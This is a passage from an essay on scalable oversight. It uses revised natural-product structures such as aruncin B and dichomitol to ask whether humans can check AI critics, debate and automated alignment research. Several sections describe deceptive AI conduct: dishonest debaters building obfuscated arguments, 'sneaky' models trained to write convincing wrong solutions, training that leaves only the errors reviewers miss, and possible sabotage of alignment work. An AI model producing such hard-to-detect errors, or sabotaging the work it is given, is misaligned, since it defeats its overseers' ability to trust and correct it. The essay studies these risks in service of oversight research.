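For a molecular structure, a blueprint would link each bond to the signals that support it. The blueprint for dichomitol would have had to include the assumption that no HMBC signal crossed more than three bonds, which chemists seldom write down in an ordinary paper. A reviewer in 2004 could then have seen that the whole structure depended on this assumption and asked what would happen if one or two signals were exceptions. But a blueprint can include only what its author has thought of, so this one would not have listed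 the correct structure among the alternatives.

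## Whether a critic who points out the error makes checking cheap again

An author can't list an alternative that never occurred to them, but somebody else may think of it. The best defence of the view that checking is easier than producing relies on this second person. Its supporters accept that finding an error in a finished answer can be very hard, but argue that confirming one is usually easy once a critic has pointed to it. If AI systems act as the critics, the human supervisor only has to confirm the errors they point out.

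### The defence and Wentworth's reply

The first commenter under Wentworth's post on halting programs made this argument with an example from computer security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program is secure, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one weakness while a defender has to search the whole program. But if someone claims that a particular line lets intruders in, an engineer can usually test the claim by trying the attack. The commenter asked for an example of software with a real weakness that was still hard to confirm after someone had described it.

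Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. If nobody can confirm the weakness, everyone will probably assume the critic was mistaken, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth offered jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that jurors often can't tell when one lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's case. Another participant thought juries probably go wrong for other reasons. A verdict can also be wrong about the facts and still follow from the arguments the jury heard.

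In chemistry, some of these cases come to light because a later calculation or synthesis can show that a critic nobody believed at the time was right. For example, the discoverers of samoquasine A corrected their own structure without giving reasons, and it was 16 years before a synthesis confirmed the correction. Critics who haven't yet been proved right are still missing from the record, as Wentworth would expect.

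A third participant raised a different objection. Suppose an AI critic reports a problem, people fix it, and the critic looks again. Each round removes one error, but confirming individual errors never shows that none are left, which is what the supervisor wants to know.

A critic who finds nothing still provides some evidence that a structure is right. If 7% of structures are wrong, and a critic finds 80% of the errors without raising false alarms, only about 1.5% of the structures that pass are wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of errors the critic finds, which the supervisor has to learn in some other way.

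### Aruncin B

Aruncin B, a compound from a Korean plant, seems at first to be a very good example of a critic making an error easy to check. The evidence against its published structure seems to include a single number from its infrared spectrum, which records the frequencies of infrared light that a compound absorbs as its bonds vibrate. A carbon–oxygen double bond gives a strong band whose position, measured in cm⁻¹, depends on the surrounding atoms.

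Elyashberg and colleagues state that aruncin B has an infrared band at 1756 cm⁻¹, which they expect only from a five-membered lactone, a ring closed by an ester group. The published structure has a six-membered ring and a separate carboxylic acid group, so it could not produce the band. A chemist could confirm this in a minute with a table of typical band positions.

But the natural sample did not have the band at 1755 cm⁻¹. Ribaucourt, Towers and colleagues (2017), in *Aruncin B*, cite a reported position of 1724 cm⁻¹ for the natural compound. They expected the corrected structure to have a band at 1755 cm⁻¹, and measured one there in their own synthetic material. Elyashberg and colleagues probably attributed the synthetic compound's band to the natural one. The infrared data were in fact the only evidence against the correction.

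Finding the error took more work. Woo's group published the structure in 2011, and chemists wanted to synthesize the compound because it was active against cancer cells. At Oxford, Ribaucourt and colleagues made the sodium salt of the published structure in both possible geometries. Every attempt to convert the salt into the free acid destroyed it, even when they added a carefully measured amount of acid at −78 °C. They therefore could not compare the published compound itself with the natural one, and they concluded that the published compound could not exist as a free acid.

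The carbon shifts of the salts also disagreed with the published data at three positions. The chemists first tried moving an ethyl group to another oxygen, but the salt of that structure was just as sensitive to acid. They then proposed a five-membered lactone, synthesized it, and found that its NMR data matched those of the natural compound.

The infrared band was still unexplained. Woo told them that nobody could find the original spectrum and that no natural material was left. Accepting the correction was still reasonable, because many NMR signals agreed and only one infrared value did not. A critic who objected to the corrected structure because of its infrared band would have pointed to a real discrepancy that any reader could confirm, but would almost certainly have been wrong about the structure.

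To confirm a flaw in a structure, the reader therefore has to confirm that the discrepancy exists, and then that a wrong structure is the best explanation for it. The first step is often trivial, but the second may require the original sample or data, or a synthesis.

### How many errors are easy to confirm

Pyrostatin B is a better example of an error that is easy to confirm. Its carbon spectrum has a methyl signal at 18.90 ppm. In the published structure, that methyl group is attached to a heteroatom (an atom other than carbon or hydrogen), but methyl groups on nitrogen or oxygen have considerably higher shifts. The structure generator used by Elyashberg and colleagues therefore excluded the published structure from the start.

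Jiménez and co-workers discovered the error in pyrostatin B's published structure after they isolated a compound from a sponge. The compound appeared to have that structure, but its spectra differed from those published for pyrostatin B. They synthesized the compound to confirm its structure, then searched the literature and found that the pyrostatin B data matched ectoine, a known substance. Anyone who had suggested ectoine earlier could have shown them the match in minutes.

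Palmarumycin B6, a fungal compound, is harder to check than it seems, because the discrepancy that looked decisive was mostly a labelling mistake. One carbon in the published structure has a predicted shift 18.71 ppm away from the measured one, but the program found that the original chemists had matched two signals to the wrong carbons. With those signals exchanged, the published structure became "quite plausible", although it was still wrong. Elyashberg and colleagues then used DFT on six candidates, and the results favoured the revised structure, which other chemists had already confirmed by synthesis and crystallography.

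The twelve cases in that study give a rough idea of how common each kind of error is. The table groups them by how Elyashberg and colleagues judged each published structure when they compared its predicted and measured carbon shifts, before searching for alternatives.

| Verdict on the published structure | Compounds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or very probably wrong | Pyrostatin B, madurastatin C1, samoquasine A, nocarbenzoxazole G, hetiamacin A, aruncin B | 6 |
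| Doubtful, and in need of further checks | Macahydantoin B, palmarumycin B6, uniflorine A, altechromone A, dichomitol | 5 |
| Accepted, although a stereocentre was wrong | Clionastatin A | 1 |

By this count, half of the twelve errors are easy to confirm once someone points to the carbons that don't fit. Elyashberg and colleagues chose the twelve to show what their method could do, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 79%. Almost all of the twelve had the wrong constitution, whereas most of the marine errors Shen and colleagues collected were in configuration, which is usually harder to check.

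That marine survey gives a second, cruder estimate. Computer-aided methods and reinterpretation of the NMR data together accounted for about 34% of the corrections, while synthesis and crystallography accounted for 47%. These figures reflect the methods chemists used, which were not always the easiest available. Yan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that most errors were found by synthesizing the proposed structure, but fast predictions of NMR shifts have become much better since then.

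Perhaps a third to a half of the known errors are easy to confirm from published data with current tools. The share among all errors is probably lower, because easily confirmed errors are more likely to appear in a survey. Only one of the twelve cases falls in the hardest group, which needs new material or a synthesis, and one case is too few to support an estimate.

Clionastatin A shows how hard it can be to confirm a critic's objection. A critic who had objected to the assignment at carbon 14 when the structure was published in 2004 would have been right, but the confirmation came from syntheses of 16 and 17 steps. A critic can also be right that a structure is wrong but propose the wrong replacement, as happened with the DP4+ calculation on cryptoconcatone H.

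Critics are most useful when they propose a specific alternative structure, as with meridane, because chemists can then compute that structure's carbon shifts and see whether it fits the data better.

### AI critics and planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors a critic misses by giving it answers whose errors they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts checked the solutions and marked the errors. AI models had made some of these errors on their own, and experts or models had inserted others deliberately.

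The AI models first judged whether each solution was correct or flawed, then had to identify the error in each flawed one. Another AI model decided whether their description of the error matched the expert's.

The scores for the first task are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. They combine the share of solutions judged correct that really were correct with the share of correct solutions that the model recognised. The table gives the best model's score on each task for six of the test sets.

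| What the models judged | Correct or flawed (F1) | Errors identified | Errors identified in a comparison test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5%, by a model that also saw the correct solution |
| Solutions that apply mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5%, by a model that also saw the correct solution |
| Medical solutions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4%, by one clinician |
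| Single sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6%, by a majority of three clinicians |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6%, by human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasoning | Not tested | 40.1% | 26.4%, by human experts |

Checking the science solutions is the task closest to checking a molecular structure. Half of the solutions were flawed, so marking every one correct would have scored 0.67, and the best score of 0.80 is only moderately good. The best model failed to identify nearly a third of the errors. Some of these failures may reflect uncertainty about where a solution first goes wrong, since even a model given the correct solution disagreed with the experts about a fifth of the time. The gap of about nine points between the two models roughly measures how much harder the task is without the correct solution.

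The last row is the most worrying for the defence. Each argument had the right verdict on a program but a wrong account of the program's errors, and both models and people usually missed the faulty reasoning. The infrared argument about aruncin B is similar, because the published structure was wrong and a reader therefore has little reason to check the number. A supervisor who rewards critics for correct verdicts may also reward bad reasoning, which may fail on the next answer.

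The models in these tests date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would very probably do better. The medical results are already encouraging, since the best model identified more than twice as many errors as the clinician did. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may differ from those a deceptive model would make. The tests also measured the critics alone, so they don't show whether a person makes better decisions with a critic's help.

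### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate tests this more directly, because a human or AI judge has to decide after hearing both sides. In experiments from 2023 and 2024 that Recchia and colleagues summarise, judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges also did better when the debaters were more capable. Most of these experiments measured whether the judge chose the right answer, and few examined whether the judge understood what was wrong with the other one.

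A dishonest debater can also make an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Each of its many steps is plausible and at least one is wrong, but even the debater who wrote it may not know which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't identify the faulty step. To the judge, this looks much like a sound argument whose opponent keeps raising vague doubts. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It undermines the defence because the judge has no specific flaw to confirm.

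Chemists can write such arguments without meaning to. Suppose the case for a structure rests on 50 HMBC signals, all of which the chemist reads as crossing two or three bonds. If each signal independently has a 2% chance of crossing more, there is a 64% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.98^50). A critic can point out that at least one signal is probably misread but may not know which one, and could make the same objection to a correct structure supported by as many signals.

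In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a way to reduce the problem. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

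They proved that an honest debater can win under this protocol without much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. The HMBC example shows how an argument can fail this condition. If the chance that each signal is unusual is 0.1% instead of 2%, the chance that at least one of the 50 is unusual falls from 64% to about 5%. An estimator would need to be very accurate about rare exceptions to tell these cases apart. Independent evidence, such as the carbon shifts, can make the conclusion less sensitive to those estimates.

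### Molecules do not learn to pass the check

Training an AI model against a check can change its answers, whereas a molecule's spectrum stays the same however chemists check it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that such training concentrates the mistakes of an AI doing research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also expects AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, and says that people may be unable to evaluate some of their arguments.

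Suppose a model makes errors in 100 of 1,000 answers and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training then removes every error of the kind that reviewers catch, ten remain. The model is much more accurate, but reviewers now catch none of its errors, so it looks perfect to them.

Published structures have gone through a milder version of this process. Chemists discard proposals that plainly conflict with the spectra, so the errors that reach a journal are mostly ones their own checks missed. The process is milder because a chemist does not submit thousands of structures to the same reviewer and adjust to each verdict, as a model can in training.

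AI systems are in some ways easier to check than molecules, because a supervisor can demand answers in an easily checked form and reject any that aren't. Recchia and colleagues describe work by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained models to support their solutions with reasoning that people or smaller models could check accurately. They also trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong but convincing solutions, which gives the checker practice against deliberate deception.

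A natural compound comes with no certificate of its structure, and the original evidence may be lost, as aruncin B's infrared spectrum was. With an AI system, a laboratory can store every step of the work and rerun it under different conditions. If the system proposes a molecular structure, the supervisor can ask which signals it assumed were normal, which alternatives it considered, and which experiment would best distinguish the top two candidates. The answers would give a critic much more to examine than most published papers do, though they would not prove that no other structure fits.

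### Which alignment research people can evaluate

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether people could evaluate alignment research done by AI. He sorts research by the tools available for judging it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but experiments can test its predictions. Experiments and formal proofs don't help much with conceptual research, so people can only think about whether an argument is good, which Carlsmith calls "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

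Conceptual research in this sense includes the overall argument that a system is safe to use and work on dangers that nobody can yet study experimentally. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because it made predictions that physicists could test.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research. Experiments on AI models are fast, and researchers can inspect and alter any part of the model, which biologists can't do with a living brain. AI systems could then help researchers get better at evaluating conceptual work, for instance by planting errors in philosophical arguments and testing which methods catch them. Much of this optimism depends on the AI systems not sabotaging the work.

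In the discussion of Carlsmith's argument, one commenter objected that experiments don't reveal their own hidden assumptions. The example was the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, which some sources put at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. The commenter believes the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. Repeating the experiment would give the same number without exposing the mistake.

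Carlsmith replied that if an AI system proposed this explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter answered that a person can usually verify an AI critic's claim that a paper has missed something specific, but not its report that nothing is missing. This is the weak point of the defence, and structure determination has the same difficulty even though it is an empirical science with many ways to test a claim.

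In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, takes a more qualified position than the general principle of 2022. He says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. He reports that the team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks for which the team has reliable answers do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning help little.

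Leike nevertheless thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, partly because progress in several areas has become measurable. For example, AI agents can try to provoke a model into misbehaving while a separate model judges the results. Anthropic says that fixing known failures, such as deception, is a good test for automated researchers because public benchmarks can measure success. In April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

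Leike plans to build an AI system that is about as good as people at alignment research and have it work on aligning more capable ones. He argues that people can check such a system because its work will be in their own field. This is an advantage over supervising a superhuman system. But the chemists who reviewed wrong structures were also judging work in their own field by people of similar ability, and they missed the errors even though they could follow the reasoning.

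For research that is hard to judge, Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would catch accidental errors, but a commenter on his essay argues that closely related models may all make the same misjudgement. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Using models from several developers would help to the extent that their training differs.

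In the same post on X, Leike says the team gave automated researchers a problem in scalable oversight because progress on it would let them work on less clear-cut alignment problems, where people can provide only weak supervision. One measure of that progress, performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between a weak supervisor's results and a strong model's best results that a method closes. Calculating it requires tasks with known answers, so a high score shows that a method works where somebody can already identify the errors.
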